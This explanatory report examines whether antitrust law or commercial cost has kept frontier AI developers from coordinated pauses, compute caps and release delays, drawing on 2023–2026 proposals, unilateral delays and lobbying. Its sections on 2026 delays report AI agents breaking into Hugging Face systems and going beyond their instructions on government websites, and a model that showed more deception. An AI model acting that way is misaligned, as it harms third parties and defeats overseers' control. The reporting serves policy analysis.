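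Better technology may eventually make it clearer whether secrecy or antitrust law has done more to keep developers from testing each other's unreleased models. In August 2026 Google DeepMind began a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as taking place in cryptographically secure environments. They are meant to let an evaluator test a private model without seeing its inner workings, while the developer can't see the questions in advance. This would not hide the results, which are valuable to a competitor, but testing would reveal fewer secrets, and antitrust law would not have changed. If developers then began to test each other's unreleased models, that would suggest secrecy had been the main obstacle.

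## Joint limits that were proposed and never agreed

A compute cap, a joint pause or a shared release schedule would require developers to build more slowly or sell less, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to do when they tested each other's models. People inside and outside the industry have suggested such limits since 2023. By early December 2026, no group of developers had announced an agreement to adopt one, though the subscribers who sued four developers in September allege that such an agreement exists.

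### Compute caps

OpenAI made an early suggestion for a compute cap in February 2023, when it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted the sentence and replied, "That point is now."

A limit on how fast training runs grow is looser than a fixed ceiling on their size. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ operations and developers would otherwise quadruple that figure every year. After three years, the largest run would use 64 × 10²⁶ operations. If developers agreed to at most double the figure each year, it would use 8 × 10²⁶, an eighth as much. Progress would slow by less than a factor of eight, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

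Letting each company only double its own largest training run would burden challengers more than the leader. The leader would keep its advantage in computing power, and a challenger couldn't catch up with one enormous run. A court might suspect that the cap was meant to protect the leader. A single ceiling for all companies would instead help challengers catch up, since they could keep growing until they reached it.

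OpenAI does not appear to have proposed terms to its rivals or explained why it didn't pursue the idea further. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The announcement shows how much OpenAI wanted more computing power, but not that it had refused any particular cap.

### The 2023 pause letter

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked that nobody train a model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The developers would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If they couldn't arrange the pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling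 for a Pause* (2023) added that companies could keep selling their existing products.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI that same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

If that was true, the pause might have done OpenAI little direct harm, because most of its rivals were still behind GPT-4 and the letter would have let them keep training up to that level. The simple explanation that a pause would hurt the company that paused therefore fits 2023 less well than one might expect. OpenAI still had reasons to refuse, since a pause would have given competitors six months to catch up, and a company that stops once on request may find it harder to refuse the next time.

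Dario Amodei has since given a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive much. Studying them to learn how to align later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

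This reason is plausible and unrelated to antitrust. But he published it three years after the event, in an essay where he had to explain why he now wanted to slow down and hadn't before. He was blunter about the obstacles in an earlier interview, saying that America's adversaries would not stop and that even modest proposals had left him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

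### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic appeared to offer to pause in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates to 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors, and that people could then lose control of them. If developers could check on each other, they wrote, Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

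A pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for when it starts and ends, and a way to settle disputes. Anthropic conceded that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who cheats could take the lead. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but an inspector outside can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race can't slow down.

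Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer at the time, since the means of verification did not exist. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was then worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public.

Favaro and Clark's list of requirements for a credible pause does not include permission under antitrust law. Anthropic knew about the issue, because in 2024 it had asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. Either the company thought verification was the harder problem, or it saw no point in discussing the legality of a pause that nobody could yet carry out. By September, Amodei was writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

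Even publishing the offer carried a small legal risk. The FTC can act against a company for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival never answers. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose managers had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which they would stop fighting their only competitor for customers. A similar case against Anthropic would be weak because its offer was much vaguer and concerned safety, though very cautious lawyers would still have deleted the sentence.

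By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, did not want to lose the technology's benefits, and believed that companies could build it safely. This is hard to reconcile with the June offer, unless he meant only a long or open-ended pause. His reasons would all still apply if Congress exempted a pause from the Sherman Act. He still wanted companies to slow down, and the law may matter more for a coordinated slowdown short of a pause.

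### A pause that starts with a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal answers several of the questions that Anthropic left open. As Felstead describes it, their scheme has five steps:

1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish the related research.
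3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models, and hold back related research.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose an Anthropic model fails in March and the repair takes until June. Under the third step, OpenAI must stop too, even though nobody has found fault with its similar model. A company could carry out all the other steps alone. The third makes the scheme a joint pause, and it is also the step that most worries an antitrust lawyer, because OpenAI's customers wait three months over a problem with a competitor's model.

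Felstead considers the legal risk lowest if OpenAI decides for itself to stop, and highest if the developers have signed a contract with each other to hire a tester, report failures and stop work. A voluntary stop is also the most likely to collapse, because OpenAI can resume in April if Google launches a model.

Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, because the developers could argue for the rule of reason. The Supreme Court accepted in *NCAA* that judges may avoid per se condemnation when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and an AI safety pause is new to them. Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standard-setting body, which by statute gets the rule of reason, but the statute protects only the body itself and not the companies that take part in it.

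#### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

According to Felstead, "the real quagmire" is that whatever makes a pause hold also helps prove an agreement. In the example, the contract shows who agreed with whom, and the notice OpenAI received in March links its decision to Anthropic's failure. Inspection reports record that OpenAI complied, and a fine for resuming early shows that it wasn't free to decide for itself. The plaintiffs in *Twombly* lost because they lacked such details.

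Cartels also use monitoring and punishment to deter cheating. Each member of a price-fixing ring can gain by secretly undercutting the others, just as a developer that has agreed to pause training can gain by secretly continuing. Judges who have learned to treat monitoring and punishment as signs of a cartel could reasonably see a resemblance.

This matters most when companies slow down together under an informal understanding. Each can claim to have acted alone, but any step they take to make the slowdown reliable weakens that claim. It matters less if the companies publicly sign an agreement to pause, because they would then admit the agreement and argue about whether it was reasonable.

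Verification is easier to separate from an agreement, because a developer can host embedded evaluators on its own, as Anthropic has done. Amodei calls this the key step in checking any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If every developer hosted evaluators and let them publish what they saw, each could check whether the others were holding back without an agreement between them, though they would still have no way to punish a company that stopped.

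### Safety as a defence

Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits of a pause, the developers would have to argue that it prevented a disaster, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the rule by arguing that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that an association of competitors could not decide otherwise for its own industry.

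The developers' defence looks much the same. Competition makes companies careless, so the competitors should agree to compete less.

The best reply is that AI differs from engineering. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. That difference isn't quite enough by itself, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. But building codes, licences and lawsuits already gave engineers strong reasons to be careful. With AI, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. The damages from a large enough catastrophe would also exceed what any developer could pay.

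The restraints also differ in scope and duration. The engineers' rule applied to every job, however simple, and had no end date. A test-triggered pause would cover only models likely to share a danger that somebody had found, and it would end when the developers had dealt with that danger. The developers could argue that they were still competing on everything else.

A judge might answer that the greater the danger, the stronger the case for asking Congress to act. The judge might also ask why a worried developer couldn't hold back its own model. The developers can reasonably reply that the public is no safer if the next company releases an equally dangerous one. That argument might persuade a court to allow a narrow pause under an independent auditor, but probably not an open-ended contract among rivals. Even a successful defence could take years, and Felstead thinks a company's general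 counsel would worry about the delay before worrying about who would win.

### Shared release timing

Proposals mostly address release timing as part of a broader plan. The 2023 letter was about training and did not cover launch dates. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would affect launches, because developers would have to stop deploying models similar to the one that failed, but it sets no shared release schedule.

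Developers could make a milder agreement to wait at least eight weeks between the end of training and a model's release, so that nobody has to cut testing short to keep up. Amodei came close to proposing this when he defined pacing as making sure companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they do.

A joint promise to delay releases by eight weeks should burden members little, because none would lose ground to another and their engineers may welcome the time. It would still be legally risky, because competitors would be agreeing to keep products from customers for longer. Felstead groups coordinated release delays with pauses as possible output restrictions.

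If companies had wanted a waiting period and their lawyers had vetoed it, that would be good evidence that antitrust concerns prevented an agreement. No such veto is publicly known, and no developer appears to have rejected a specific proposal for a waiting period. Companies may have wanted one and kept quiet on legal advice, or they may never have seriously considered it.

### What a three-month pause would cost

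Under a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, a developer would keep its existing sales and lose only the growth from new models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Assume that it would otherwise climb steadily to a rate of $75 billion over the following year, that all of this growth depends on new models, that every serious competitor pauses too, and that the pause only delays the growth by three months.

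OpenAI's revenue would then stay at an annual rate of $50 billion for three months before starting to climb. Over the year it would take in about $57 billion instead of $62.5 billion, or about 9 percent less. The loss would start later than the pause, because OpenAI could still release models it had finished training.

The estimate depends heavily on the growth assumed. If only half of the growth came from new models, OpenAI would lose about $2.7 billion. If its revenue would otherwise have doubled, it would lose about $11 billion. The Journal found that revenue had hardly changed in two months, which points to a lower figure, though a company whose sales have stalled may badly need a new model. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since OpenAI would have had to pay for computing power to serve the extra customers.

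Leaving one strong competitor out of a joint limit would be expensive. If a tenth of OpenAI's customers switched to that competitor for the year, the loss would roughly double. Investors could react even more strongly. At the valuation Fortune gave for Anthropic in June, a 1 percent fall would have reduced the company's value by almost $10 billion.

The legal cost could also run into billions. Suppose four developers together sell $50 billion of subscriptions a year, and a jury decides that a pause made those subscriptions worth 5 percent less for a year. The damages would be $2.5 billion, or $7.5 billion after tripling, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four. For a company that assumed it would pay the whole award if it lost, and put the chance of losing at one in five, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion. That is well below the $5.5 billion in lost revenue,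 but the figures are close enough that different assumptions could make the legal cost larger.

People in the industry have mostly blamed competition. Huamani reported that in July 2026 senior employees of several developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But a joint pause is meant to relieve the pressure a company would face if it slowed down alone. Competition between the developers is therefore a better explanation for why none of them stops first than for why they have not agreed to stop together.

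A developer that agreed to a pause or a strict compute cap could lose billions in growth, and an antitrust lawsuit could also cost it billions. Either risk could have been reason enough to refuse, so the absence of these agreements doesn't by itself show which one deterred developers.

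## Slowing down alone and lobbying for binding limits

A developer that wants a slower race can, without its rivals' agreement, hold back its own models or ask for a law that would restrict every developer. Both steps carry little or no antitrust risk, though both can cost a lot of money. If antitrust law is the main obstacle to restraint, we would expect companies to take these steps fairly often.

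### Delays by a single company

The first well-known delay came in February 2019, when OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. It released the full model nine months later. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release.

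OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2, because it was not a product. Anthropic's delay looks like a big sacrifice in hindsight, because the public's attention went to ChatGPT in the meantime, but few people in early 2022 could have known how many customers a chatbot would attract. The delays of 2026 are better evidence, since by then developers knew what a new model was worth.

| Developer | Announced or reported | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
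|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A security breach and a coming model's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Training of its latest models | Until it had additional safeguards | A need for more safeguards, after agents exceeded their instructions |
| OpenAI | 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved; a successor came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
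| Anthropic | 30 November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | 30 November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | An experiment with a speed limit |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that smaller runs continued while the largest planned one stayed on hold. In July, OpenAI's models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be an internal test. OpenAI also thought Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

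刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases but new models were still coming soon. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The timing was awkward because investors were already disappointed with the company's growth and its quarterly operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

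In September OpenAI stopped training again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

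GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of costly restraint by OpenAI, because the company had planned to sell the model within weeks. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so not selling it protected OpenAI's business as well as its customers.

Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on its models' abilities to areas such as alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause may be the most expensive of these steps, since it can keep finished models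 from paying customers.

### What the delays cost, and how much time they bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the pause would do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate of the delay as 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods until January, and the delayed model will benefit from whatever they find.

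The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Lifland's group estimated that keeping up the wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

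*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

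A delay that adds little safety can still be expensive for the company. Anthropic told investors that its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to 刘. Suppose the next model would add 20 percent to that, or $13 billion a year. Releasing it six weeks late would then cost about $1.5 billion in sales. The loss would be smaller if customers waited, and larger if they moved to OpenAI and stayed.

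Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay that offering.

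Restraint can also bring in business. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, slowing down alone costs less overall than the lost sales suggest, and these delays are less impressive as sacrifices. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

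### What safety frameworks promise if a rival moves first

In a published safety framework, a company describes its future decisions before anyone knows how expensive they will be. Several frameworks allow weaker safeguards if competitors don't adopt similar ones.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm the release, publicly admit the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

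There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival has already put a tool for designing pathogens on the internet, OpenAI protects few people by withholding an equivalent tool. But two companies with such clauses can each treat the other's lapse as a reason to relax their own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, since each company could weaken its safeguards to just above the other's last level.

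In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

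The original promise didn't require any rival's consent, so antitrust law can't explain why Anthropic dropped it. Competition can explain the decision, whether the company was worried about its revenue or about leaving frontier development to others. The November delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to hold back a training run, though it is no longer committed to doing so.

The most demanding promise is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits OpenAI to help a leading rival instead of competing with it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if recent trends held for another year or two, the industry was likely to get what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. By Anthropic's own account, then, the trigger may be close.

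OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing, and it could keep competing without breaking the promise in its Charter. It could doubt Amodei's forecast, deny that Anthropic is the kind of rival the Charter describes, or believe that it will build AGI first. The Charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which would bring back the antitrust problem.

### The right to lobby together

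Rivals may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned together for laws against heavy trucks. The railroads' publicist had disguised campaign material as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even by companies that want to hurt a competitor.

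*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to officials. Large coal companies and a union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to the government, which made it harder for small mines to compete. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not violate antitrust law. The rule is now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

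OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore jointly hire a lobbyist, draft a bill that caps compute and ask Congress to pass it. Their employees have already done something similar. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people who work at frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

The protection covers companies asking the government for a restraint, but not agreeing to impose it themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C. refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city changed the law to do so, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se. Similarly, four developers may ask Congress to order a pause, but they can't safely stop training together while they wait for Congress to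 act.

The lobbying also has to be aimed at a government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code, but the Court refused to treat the association as a legislature. Developers who write a restrictive standard in their own industry body, hoping that Congress will copy it, could face the same problem.

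A petition is also unprotected if it is a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor. The *Pennington* opinion lets judges admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other dealings. A careful lawyer would therefore keep release plans out of any meeting about a joint bill. But these risks are manageable, and companies in many industries routinely lobby together.

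### What developers asked for and what they opposed

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue developers that caused serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

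Amodei described Anthropic's part in a post that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that every large AI company detested the bill and that it had almost no chance unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent weeks on amendments he hoped the industry would tolerate. The other companies still found the bill too strict, but Anthropic sent a letter of cautious support. An investor made what Amodei called mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

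Amodei is defending his own record here and has a reason to make the others look stubborn, but their opposition is public. SB 1047 would have applied to all the leading American developers, so none would have fallen behind another by obeying it. Supporting it also carried no antitrust risk.

OpenAI opposed the main state bill and said that such rules belonged in federal law. That is a fair objection to 50 sets of state rules, and Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman warned the Senate against requiring government approval before a model's release, the sort of federal rule he had once requested.

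The next California bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support. Amodei says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, and the bill's sponsor had to compromise before even one other large company would stay neutral. If so, companies resisted a law that would barely have slowed them down.

People in the industry have also spent heavily to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up political funds too. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. An executive's donation is not company policy, but Brockman's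 suggests that OpenAI is not desperate for binding limits.

#### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

Anthropic made its strongest requests for regulation in 2026. In June it asked for mandatory testing of powerful models and for the government to have the power to block them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing.

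| | June essay | Leaked October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or the bodies they license |
| Who can block a model | The government, for four kinds of risk | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent danger | The government, including during training, by a defined process |
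| State laws | Not covered in the testing proposal | Overrides several kinds of state safety rule | States free to go further in most areas |
| Waiting period for AI research | None | None reported | 60 to 90 days at first |

The October draft was weaker than the essays before and after it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic took the thresholds from California law.

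Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence, so they could compete for business by offering the easiest audits. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users, but would not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim preferred Anthropic's provisions on security and on automated AI research, but concluded that business interests had won.

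Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and was never the company's full wish list. Amodei admitted in his December post that the draft overrode too much state law, and said he had not read it. He insisted that Anthropic has asked for the same things in private as in public. That is hard to accept in the case of evaluators, whom the government would authorise and inspect under the June essay's proposal.

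Amodei's defence of the courts is better. He argued that an agency that can block any model at will doesn't need a careful procedure and may approve more than it should, while one that must persuade a judge has to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Amodei gives a reason to have a judge review the decision, but he doesn't explain why the judge should weigh only the harms of blocking.

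By November Anthropic was asking for much more. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that federal law should "primarily be a floor" and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm. Anthropic would probably not have volunteered the second point if it only wanted a comfortable law.

Some critics think Anthropic wants strict rules because they would shut out smaller competitors. Mandatory testing could have that effect, since large companies can more easily afford it. The waiting period is harder to explain this way because it would restrict the developers with the best new models, including Anthropic.

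### When only joint action would help

Companies rarely delay for long on their own, which seems to support the cost explanation. The usual reply is that a company may want everyone to slow down but see no point in doing it alone.

Anthropic's numbers fit that reply fairly well. It will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company that feared being overtaken would behave this way, but so would one that expected the law to fail and wanted credit for proposing it. The request is therefore weaker evidence than the 14-day wait.

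The reply doesn't excuse developers from every precaution, though, because some work whatever rivals do. A developer that keeps thieves away from its model weights, or stops its agents from breaking into other people's computers, makes the public safer even if nobody copies it. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else.

The reply is weakest on lobbying. A company that would slow down if its rivals had to should welcome a law that binds them all. Yet most of the large developers opposed SB 1047 and bargained over SB 53, though neither bill required a slowdown. They could say that an American law would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is a serious argument against a long pause, but it gives developers little reason to oppose having to write a safety plan.

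Suppose a company would oppose a law like SB 1047 with probability 0.7 if commercial cost is what stops it from slowing down, and 0.3 if antitrust is. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of the cost explanation at 70 percent for a company that opposed the bill and 30 percent for one that supported it. These figures ignore honest disagreement about the bill's merits, so they probably overstate the difference. But they suggest that the two explanations may fit different companies, and that cost explains OpenAI and Meta in 2024 better than it explains Anthropic in late 2026.

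Supporting regulation has also carried little risk for AI companies so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that American legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A company that backs a 60-day wait after that will face a real chance of having to obey it.

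Even sincere support for a binding law doesn't show that antitrust is what keeps a developer from making a private agreement. A developer that simply distrusted its rivals would ask for the same law, because a government can punish those that break it.

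## The public calls to slow down in September 2026 and the lawsuit over them

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all publicly supported a slower pace of AI development. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Congress had not changed the Sherman Act that summer, so a change in the law can't explain why the executives had become more willing to slow down. But once they were willing, antitrust law could prevent them from coordinating a slowdown, and the weeks around the lawsuit are the best chance so far to see whether it did.

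### From a petition to a lawsuit

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The senior signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

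OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing, Axios reported.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

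The other three executives answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the same reply, which Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier* reproduces, he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but said the details "need working through".

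Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. On Monday, 14 September, President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax. The same day, Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI could start work without first needing an antitrust exemption or a new law. On Tuesday Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers sued on Friday.

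### What Amodei wanted a waiver for

Amodei's plan had three parts. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, so that part needed no waiver. Talks between governments didn't need one either, because the Sherman Act doesn't restrict them. The legal difficulty was in coordination among companies, and Amodei thought only some forms of it were legally challenging.

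In a passage quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that it would be useful for the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

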